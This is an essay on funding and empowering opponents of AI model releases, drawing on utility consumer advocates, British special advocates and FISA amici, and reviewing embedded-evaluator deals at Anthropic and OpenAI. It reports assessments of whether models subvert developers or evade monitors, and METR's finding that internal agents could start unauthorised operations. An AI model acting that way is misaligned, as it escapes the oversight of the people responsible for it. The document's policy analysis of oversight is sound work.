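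In a 2006 case in Illinois, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for $337 million more a year and a return on equity (the profit allowed on shareholders' money) of 11 per cent. The advocate hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The regulator's staff recommended 10.19 per cent, but the regulator went further towards the advocate's position and set 10.045 per cent.

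Fremeth and colleagues analysed all 1,349 major price reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. Regulators in states with an advocate allowed returns that were on average 0.45 percentage points lower, which reduced an average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 per cent. Household prices were also lower relative to business prices. Utilities in these states went through fewer reviews, perhaps because they controlled their costs more tightly or delayed asking for more money when they expected opposition. An AI developer that expected a capable opponent might likewise prepare a better safety case, or drop a weak one before anyone saw it.

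States did not create advocates at random, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that political conditions predicted the creation of an advocate better than economic ones. A legislature that sides with customers might both create an advocate and encourage regulators to be strict, and the advocate would then get credit for the strictness. Fremeth and colleagues followed states over time and used an instrumental variable, a statistical technique that isolates variation not explained by other causes. Their result is therefore more convincing than a simple comparison of states, though it still depends on a good instrument.

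The study is strong evidence that advocates change outcomes, but it does not show that they improve decisions. If regulators had been allowing utilities too much profit, the 0.45-point cut was a correction, but if the earlier returns were about right, it could leave too little money to maintain the network. Some of what households gained may also have come from shops and factories rather than from shareholders. The equivalent finding in AI would be that models came out later or with tighter safeguards, which would leave open whether those changes prevented harm.

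An advocate may settle a case instead of arguing it to a decision. The British economist Stephen Littlechild studied Florida, where the state's public counsel often negotiated a settlement directly with a utility and then brought it to the regulator. Customers got price reductions, and in return the utility might get more flexibility in its accounting. Littlechild thought customers did well out of these settlements. A permanent office is better placed than an occasional objector to negotiate them, because it knows the business and will deal with the same company again. But a regulator that receives an agreed deal hears no argument against it, which was also the danger in *Amchem*.

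California has both an advocate's office and intervenor compensation. The office had 137 authorised positions and took part in 176 proceedings in 2012. Its acting director told the auditor that outside groups complemented its work by bringing other expertise, raising issues the office did not address, or giving an issue a different emphasis. The office argues for the lowest reasonable prices for customers in general, so it would be poorly suited to argue for people with disabilities who need a particular telephone service. In one proceeding, an outside group argued for them.

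### Why a regulator needs a third party

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, contains the best-known theoretical argument for giving organised outsiders a role in regulation. Regulators and companies that deal with each other for years learn to cooperate, and an informal discussion often fixes a problem faster than a prosecution. The same familiarity can lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. To guard against capture without giving up cooperation, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism. A public interest group would receive all the information the regulator has, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same power to take the company to court, so that it could act on its own if the regulator overlooked a violation.

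The company could try to win over the group as well. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted the position to be contestable, so that a group that had grown too friendly with the company could lose it to a rival.

Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz made a more modest proposal in *Regulatory Contrarians* (2011). Their contrarian is a person or office attached to a regulator but partly independent of it, whose job is to watch and publicly criticise it. One example is the National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the American tax authority and reports on its failings. Contrarians are cheap and easy to create, but also easy to ignore, because they cannot overrule anyone and rely on access, expertise and publicity.

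Both theories assume there is a regulator to watch. An outside group that opposed an AI release would face the developer alone, with no official whose inaction it could correct. Anthropic's stress-testing team looks something like a contrarian, but it criticises the company that pays it. Full tripartism would need a public body with authority over releases, or at least a law that let a recognised group go to court.

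### Kept critics and professional objectors

An opponent that depends on the decision-maker for money has a reason to prefer arguments the decision-maker is likely to accept. TURN earned 89 per cent of its revenue from intervenor compensation in 2011–12, and the commission it argued before decided every award. The law firm Downey Brand, in *Court of Appeal Again Rejects CPUC Intervenor Compensation Award*, says such awards have become the main source of funds for many of the groups. The statute limits the risk by tying payment to the written record, and the groups can challenge a reduction in court. Neither safeguard removes this incentive, which I think is a bigger worry than outright corruption because nobody would notice the objections that a group never made.

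The complaint about professional objectors is easier to document. Ten groups received 84 per cent of the money in the five years the auditor examined, and TURN alone received about half. Sforza, of the *Orange County Register*, reports that TURN was awarded $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024. In California's separate scheme for insurance, Consumer Watchdog received 96.78 per cent of the fees in 2025, according to Araullo (*Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*).

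Concentration has advantages, however. TURN has 12 lawyers and five policy analysts who work on about 100 proceedings in a typical year, and they surely know more about electricity pricing than a newcomer would. A one-time volunteer will make the mistakes that Steel and Morris made. But concentration threatens loyalty, because one organisation's priorities come to be treated as everybody's. The auditor's review offers some reassurance about the utility scheme. As many as ten groups claimed compensation in a single proceeding, and participants in one case ranged from the state's farmers to residents defending a single road.

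Delay worries companies most, and it also matters to patients waiting for a drug. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that California's insurance commissioner proposed changes to the insurance scheme after complaints that it could lead to delays and extra costs for consumers. None of the studies above measures how much time paid opponents add. The power-line case took three years, but a large and unpopular project might have taken nearly as long without them. Jacobs (2024), reviewing attempts to open energy regulation to the public, finds that modest reforms can succeed while ambitious ones generally falter, because participation has to compete with effectiveness and expertise. An AI scheme could copy California's rule that the commission must refuse payment to anyone who tries to delay or obstruct its work. A fixed deadline would help even more, if it left enough time to do the work.

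Whoever selects the critic can choose a weak or sympathetic one. A regulator that favours a policy can fund its allies, as the FTC's opponents said it did. A governor can appoint a timid advocate, and a company can invite reviewers it expects to be agreeable. Each arrangement is safer if critics who were not selected can still take part and claim their costs, so that a weak official opponent doesn't shut out a stronger one.

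### Who pays AI evaluators now

The organisations that examine frontier models from outside rely on a mix of donations, free services and company contracts. METR is the richest of the independent ones with published figures. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to CNBC (2026), compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a commitment may be paid over several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one philanthropic initiative, more than METR's total contributions for that year. METR has clearly grown a great deal, but its yearly income has not necessarily grown fivefold.

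METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Its general policy, according to its website, is to accept no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free use of the companies' models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a METR disclosure that this use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some METR staff are also close friends or partners of people at the companies, and METR shares a building with some of the companies' staff. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves these others, which METR discloses.

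Philanthropic funding can be unreliable, as the history of consumer groups shows. Boyer writes that private foundations paid to set up many American advocacy groups but by the mid-1970s had begun restricting their grants to particular subjects. The groups had few alternatives, so they turned to government funding, and lost much of that a few years later. An evaluator that depends on a handful of donors could end up in the same position if the donors' interests change or they come to dislike its conclusions.

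Some companies pay their evaluators openly. Anthropic hired staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as embedded evaluators and said it would fund the work directly because it was important and urgent. NPR notes that Accenture also has a commercial relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Accenture therefore has two reasons to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

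Developers also have power over their critics because they control access to their models. Anthropic has given six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes a system with three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR, the only evaluator at the top level, does not, although Anthropic may ask it to remove narrowly defined secrets. This is generous by industry standards, but Anthropic decides who belongs at which level, so an evaluator hoping to move up has much the same incentive to please the company as one hoping for a contract.

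SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, is an example of an evaluator with weak bargaining power. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with Astra before the release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. A larger grant would not have given SecureBio more time with the model. For now, rushed outside evaluation is a much bigger problem than outsiders delaying AI releases.

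### A pooled fund

If every developer pays into a common fund and the fund chooses the critics, no developer can punish a critic by cancelling a contract. The most detailed proposal for such a fund is Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025). Leading companies would contribute a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the suggested 0.05 per cent, a company spending $19 billion would pay about $10 million and one spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and select and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with only one company would have to rotate after a set period, and could report interference through a protected channel.

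Koivula and Tlaie compare the cost with what large American companies already pay their financial auditors. They also cite the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. The Enron case supports their claim that whoever pays an examiner can influence the result. Pooling the companies' money may not remove that influence. The Frontier Model Forum, which the companies fund, would convene the founding members and supply the first money, and a fund that had displeased all its contributors might have trouble collecting the next contributions. A compulsory levy set by law would be stronger, because the companies would have to pay it whether or not they liked last year's reports, just as utility customers in California have to pay for TURN.

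The plan also pays for assessment rather than opposition. The audit proposal from Brundage and colleagues would do the same, though they too want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, includes independent verification organisations, which a government would license to test whether companies meet safety criteria. California has enacted two laws on the subject. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom developed the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight such organisations might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers.

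None of these three schemes, as described, pays anyone to argue that a model should stay unreleased. The pooled fund could do so with small changes. It could reserve part of its money for counter-cases and invite applications from groups that say whose interests they represent. It could borrow California's hardship test to exclude rival developers, which can afford to make their own objections. The test of substantial contribution would need changing, because the company whose decision was being challenged would judge whether the challenge had contributed anything. A panel that neither side controls could instead judge whether an objection was accurate and relevant, and pay for a good one even if it did not change the decision.

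### The price of one challenge

The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and included no new experiments. Suppose an opponent of a release does the same amount of reading and analysis, runs one new test of the safeguards, and writes and presents a counter-case. The estimate below uses 160 working hours a month and $300 an hour for salary, overheads and management, or $48,000 per person-month. California's commission used a range of $155 to $390 an hour for a highly experienced expert in 2009 and 2010, so $300 is not excessive. The time for the test and presentation and the cost of computing are guesses.

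| Task | Person-months | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the safety case and finding defeaters | 4 | $192,000 |
| Designing and running one new test | 2 | $96,000 |
| Writing and presenting the counter-case | 1 | $48,000 |
| Computing and equipment | – | $50,000 |
| Total | 7 | $386,000 |

If AI specialists cost twice as much per hour, which is quite possible given what the companies pay them, the total rises to $722,000. Both figures are in the range of the larger Californian awards. A levy that raised $10 million could pay for at least a dozen such challenges a year.

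The price of a single challenge leaves out the cost of keeping people available. Seven person-months of work fits into a four-week release schedule only if seven people are ready to start on the first day. Keeping them available all year would cost about $4 million at the lower rate, whether they challenged one release or ten. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) said that each of the organisation's three main lines of work could use a similar amount, about $5 million, in 2026.

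This counts against a scheme modelled on intervenor compensation alone. California can pay people afterwards because a price review gives them months to prepare and ends in a formal decision to which they can attach a claim, whereas an AI release does neither. A permanent office, or a multi-year grant to an independent group, fits the timetable better. Compensation could then cover the smaller groups whose interests the main opponent neglects.

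Hiring the seven people may be harder than paying them. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the organisation struggles to find enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Most people with the right skills work for the developers, used to work for them, or might want to. Robin Bloomfield, the safety engineer who took part in the DeepMind review, told NPR that anyone with the expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under review. A fund that demanded complete separation from the industry would therefore have few applicants. It would do better to require disclosure of industry ties, bar people who hold shares in the developer, and set a waiting period before an opponent may work for that developer.

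## Arguing from evidence that cannot be made public

An opponent with money and staff still needs evidence, and the best evidence against a release is often secret. Suppose a developer's testers find a series of messages that gets a model to help anyone attack a hospital's computers. This would be a strong reason to delay the release, but publishing the messages would give them to attackers, so the hospital's patients may never learn that the weakness exists.

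Other evidence is secret because competitors would want it. A technique that makes a model more powerful but reveals less of its thinking, as The Information reported of OpenAI's Astra, is both a valuable trade secret and a reason to doubt that anyone can monitor the model. Information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, according to a source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and this leads to arguments and redactions. Commercial secrets can stay valuable for years, whereas details of a dangerous flaw may become harmless once the developer has fixed it. A company may also be tempted to call a fact confidential because it is embarrassing, and outsiders who can't see the fact can't tell whether the company has done this.

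Courts that hear evidence from spies and informants have a similar problem. Britain and the United States have responded by letting lawyers with security clearance see secret evidence and argue about it on behalf of people who aren't allowed to see it.

### Special advocates in Britain

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who argues for a person's interests on evidence that person may not see. Parliament created the role in the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997. A year earlier, in *Chahal v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against the British government, which wanted to deport a Sikh activist to India as a threat to national security. No British court had been able to examine the secret case against him properly.

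When a case of this kind reaches the commission, the government divides its evidence into open and closed material. The Attorney General appoints the special advocate, who may talk freely with the person and his ordinary lawyers until she receives the closed material. After that, she needs the commission's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government can object to her request. They may still write to her, but she may only acknowledge receipt.

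In the closed hearing, she questions the government's witnesses, argues for disclosing some of the evidence, and makes the person's case on the evidence that stays closed. If the commission orders the government to disclose something, the government can refuse, but then it may not rely on that material.

The ban on discussion can make a good answer impossible. Suppose the closed material includes an informant's claim to have seen a man meet a terrorist in Leeds on 4 May. The man may have spent that day at his sister's wedding in Cardiff, where 100 guests saw him. His special advocate can't ask him where he was, and he doesn't know that he should tell her. She can argue that the informant is unreliable, but she can't produce the alibi.

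The European Court considered this difficulty in *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). Eleven men had complained about a law under which Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial after the attacks of September 2001. The Court accepted that a special advocate could partly make up for secrecy by testing the evidence and arguing for the detainee, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give her effective instructions.

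The Court therefore examined what the government had told each man. Five had received detailed open allegations, such as meetings with named suspects on particular dates, and the Court found no violation in their cases. It found a violation for four others. Two of them knew the government accused them of raising money for terrorists and had seen evidence about the money, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was closed.

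British lawyers call the minimum a person must be told the "gist". Later in 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, required that a gist be given to people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements without a trial. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), however, the Supreme Court did not require one for an immigration officer who claimed the Home Office had discriminated against him. How much a person must be told therefore depends partly on what is at stake for them.

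Special advocates have sometimes made a difference. In March 2004 the commission ruled in favour of a Libyan detainee known as M because the evidence did not justify the government's suspicion of him. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision and said that special advocates made it possible for detainees to obtain justice. Most of the other detainees lost their appeals, which could mean that the government had better evidence against them or that their advocates couldn't answer it.

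Some of the strongest criticism comes from the special advocates themselves. Ian Macdonald, a leading immigration barrister, resigned as a special advocate in 2004 because he believed he was giving false legitimacy to indefinite detention. In 2011 dozens of special advocates opposed a government plan to extend closed hearings to ordinary civil claims, calling such hearings inherently unfair. They complained that they had no practical way to call their own witnesses, that the government often disclosed material late, and that they could rarely challenge an official's claim that disclosure would harm national security. Parliament extended the hearings in 2013 despite their objections.

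These complaints come from experienced barristers who could appeal to a judge. Someone arguing against an AI release on secret evidence would face the same difficulties, and at present there is no judge they could appeal to.

### Friends of the court in the United States

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the American government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance for foreign intelligence. It usually hears only the government, because a target who knew about the application would change their behaviour. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed that the court had for years approved the collection of records of most Americans' phone calls. The court had done so without hearing an opposing lawyer argue that the law didn't allow it.

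Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The court must keep a list of at least five people who can serve as an amicus curiae, an outsider who helps judges by presenting arguments. It must appoint one when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds that inappropriate, and may appoint one in other cases. The amicus can argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology, and may see the material that the court considers relevant, but has no client and can't appeal.

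The court has generally appointed friends of the court at most a handful of times a year, although it receives hundreds of applications. Most applications are routine and raise no new legal question.

The known effects of friends of the court are modest. In 2015 Amy Jeffress, a former federal prosecutor, argued that the FBI should not search communications collected from foreigners abroad for evidence of ordinary crimes by Americans. The judge disagreed, but he ordered the government to report to the court when such searches produced information about an American. In 2018 another judge agreed with three friends of the court that the FBI's rules for searching these communications were inadequate. The government appealed and lost, and the FBI then required agents to record which searches concerned Americans and to write down a reason before reading the results.

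The case of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, showed the limits of the system. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the FBI had made at least 17 significant errors or omissions in its four applications to watch him. The court had approved all four without hearing from a friend of the court. The law calls for one when a case raises a new legal question, but the problem with the Page applications was factual.

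Under rules Congress changed in 2024, the court must normally appoint a friend of the court for its yearly review of the main programme for collecting foreigners' communications, but the same amendments tied these friends more closely to the issues the court identifies. An opponent who may answer only the decision-maker's questions will find it hard to raise a danger the decision-maker has overlooked. Disputes about AI releases are mostly about facts, such as what a model can do and whether the safeguards work, so a friend limited to legal questions would be little help.

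### How deep an outsider's access can go

AI companies have no equivalent of the closed hearing, but they show secret material to outside evaluators. Some evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, while others can study its internal workings. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access, which they believe match the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

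- At the lowest level, the evaluator has "black-box" access, which means that she can question the model and see what it writes, and receives minimal information about it.
- At the middle level, she also sees some of the model's internal state, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and receives substantial information about its training and safeguards.
- At the highest level, she has full access to the model's internals, can train it further to see what it is capable of, and receives comprehensive information.

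Deeper access helps an evaluator find rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that answer (0.9999^1,000 is about 0.905). If customers ask it a million times, the model will give the dangerous answer about 100 times. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs may be able to estimate how often the dangerous answer would occur without waiting for it to appear.

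Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators also often get days rather than weeks with a model, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about access, because an evaluator could leak a secret or unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. Other industries reduce these risks with supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of who opened which file.

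These levels describe access to a model. Someone arguing against a release would also want to know how the company behaved, for example whether it switched off its monitoring or whether an engineer objected. They would need internal documents and conversations with staff to find out, which is the main reason for placing evaluators inside the company.

### From approval rights to embedded evaluators

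Until recently, a developer could usually stop an evaluator from publishing. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots and says that METR did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes company contracts that required evaluators to submit their work for written approval before publishing. Results from an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results.

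The practice continued into 2026. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. A communications department has an interest in how the public sees a product, so its review is harder to justify than a security check.

After the attack on Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. More than 100 researchers and others then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods and terms of access. It also calls for companies to use several evaluating organisations and to let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Another of its conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant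 business with the developer. Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, would probably struggle to meet that condition.

In negotiations, the companies offered less than they had promised. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said the talks also covered having company employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators already familiar to it controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

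### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that quotes Anthropic's post at length.

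Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. If METR is willing to object, Anthropic has a reason to redact sparingly, because a public objection could embarrass the company more than the redacted text would have.

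METR has these rights because it is at the highest of Anthropic's three levels. The middle level carries similar publication rights but less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level and needs approval to publish. Anthropic can therefore hold back a finding about biological weapons more easily than one about a model's misbehaviour, although the public has just as much at stake.

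The six must not share what they learn with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the six can't ask anyone else at METR for a second opinion.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says that large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. A more basic difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

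### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Unlike Anthropic, it gave each of them a limited task.

Six people from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will work within OpenAI for four months. According to the announcements quoted by thezvi, they will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

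Transluce, a research laboratory, will spend six weeks examining how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they leave out. The role of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, sounds more like a technical service than an outside examination. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although the company will also publish some of what it learns.

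| Agreement | Access | Who chooses the questions | Publication | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Close to that of risk staff, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | METR, according to Anthropic | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute publicly | No end date reported |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Four claims agreed in advance | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Four months |
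| OpenAI and METR | Models and records from one training run | METR, within that run | After redaction of confidential information | Not reported |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests, safety case documents and researchers | Agreed topic: the quality of OpenAI's tests | No public results about internal-only models | Six weeks; about eight more planned for 2027 |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Agreed topic: training runs | Some findings as the work goes on | Not reported |

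OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what an employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, for instance, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm it or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and the records were unavailable, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps Apollo from publishing gossip about OpenAI as fact. It also lets OpenAI keep an accurate and damaging statement out of a report, though Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

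### Altman's promise of "employee-like access"

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's general description, however, lists discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers among the resources assessors receive, depending on what each evaluation needs.

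OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantial conversation. An employee with a serious worry is therefore the least likely to use this route, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

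Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment covers less than METR had proposed. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

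OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing the safety claims. OpenAI also links the agreements to the White House accord it signed in September, which calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

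The critics are right about the promise, because an employee can normally talk to colleagues without an approved list. A narrower assessment may still be useful. Apollo doesn't need every Slack message to find out whether a training run rewarded deception, and a team with one question and four months may learn more about it than a team expected to watch everything. The restrictions do more harm to someone who wants to oppose a release, because a company that sets the questions can leave out the one it would find hardest to answer. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting each assessor choose one topic without OpenAI's agreement.

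### How dependence on access softens findings

An evaluator that offends a developer may not be invited back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR is unusually frank about how this affected its own work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

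METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that did not need their approval. This arrangement improved on METR's earlier contracts, but METR lists several ways the companies still influenced the result.

- Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company took part and withdrew.
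- Companies could redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, and it removed some interesting supporting details without saying where.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

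METR says that its reliance on good relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It stands by its conclusions, and there is good reason to take it seriously. Its main finding, that the companies' agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, was unflattering to the companies. METR also published a list of its compromises, which it would not have done if it wanted to hide them.

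Still, the omissions deprive outsiders of useful information. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers would want to know which one is safer. A reader who finds no criticism of a company on some point can't tell whether METR found nothing wrong or found a problem it couldn't quite prove.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows the same pressure. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They worried that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. That concern is honourable, since the public would be worse informed if outsiders were banned, but it gives developers leverage even if they never make a threat.

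Personal connections may add to the pressure. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, observes that the same names recur across evaluators' boards and that many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. If evaluators share donors and friends, four of them provide less independent checking than four unconnected evaluators would. This shared background doesn't show that evaluators are too gentle with the companies, since it could also push them to exaggerate the danger.

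### Reporting findings and representing people

An embedded evaluator reports what she finds, whichever side it helps. A special advocate reads the same evidence on someone's behalf and argues for the result that serves that person's interests. None of the agreements at Anthropic or OpenAI gives anyone the advocate's job.

The difference affects what each of them looks for. METR's pilot was about AI agents acting without permission, so METR could properly have left out a fact that mattered only to hospitals. An advocate for patients would start from that fact, and she would also need to talk to the people she represents. If a developer's safety case assumed that a hospital could restore its records within two hours of an attack, an evaluator might have no reason to doubt it, while the hospital's technicians could know that it takes two days.

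One person could in principle do both jobs, and the shortage of qualified people is a reason to allow it. She would already know the evidence, and the developer would have to trust only one outsider with its secrets. The amici curiae who assist the surveillance court's judges come close to this, since they can also argue for privacy.

In practice the two duties conflict. If a test shows that a safeguard works well, the evaluator should report it prominently. An advocate must not conceal or misstate the result, but she would spend her time on the safeguards that work badly. Readers who know that the evaluator will later argue against the release may reasonably suspect that she designed her tests to support that argument. The developer may also tell her less. And if she represents patients who would gain from an early release as well as those at risk from an attack, she has the divided loyalty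 that American courts found in *Amchem*.

It would be better for the evaluators and a separate advocate to have access to the same evidence. The evaluators would run tests and write their report. The advocate would read the full report, question the evaluators and the developer's staff, ask for further tests, and write the case against release, including a public version that leaves out the secrets. She would meet the hospitals and patients she represents before she saw any confidential evidence. The developer would give them a summary, such as "the model can help an unskilled person break into one common type of hospital system", without the messages that make it do so.

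The British ban on later discussion could be much looser in decisions about releasing a model. In a terrorism case, a question about 4 May might tell a suspect which of his friends is an informant, but asking a hospital how long it takes to restore its records reveals almost nothing about a model. A neutral person could check the advocate's questions for secrets before she sent them, and most would probably pass. Questions about a flaw that the developer had not yet fixed would need more care, because hospital staff could leak them.

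AI companies could also copy the British rule about evidence the government refuses to disclose. A developer could keep anything secret from the advocate, but if it withheld the test results behind a claim, it could not use that claim to justify the release.

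## Who must hear the objection and answer it

How much an advocate against release can achieve depends on her powers over the people who decide. In Britain, a judge enforces the rule about undisclosed evidence. An AI company could adopt the same rule and drop it a week before a launch, and even a well-funded advocate with full access could do little except complain.

Suppose a patients' association believes that a model due for release on 1 March will help attackers shut down hospitals. The association could have any of four powers.

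- To be heard: someone who can change the decision has to consider the association's case before 1 March.
- To receive reasons: the decider has to reply in writing to its main points. A statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count.
- To suspend the decision: the release waits while someone considers the objection.
- To appeal: someone other than the original decider can overturn the result.

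An appeal depends on reasons, because nobody can review a decision without knowing why the decider made it. Suspension burdens other people the most, including patients who would benefit from an early release, so courts grant it sparingly. When deciding whether to halt something before a trial, an American federal judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether he would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the harms to each side compare, and what the public interest requires. Suspension matters most when a developer plans to publish the model itself for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies.

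### The board committee at OpenAI

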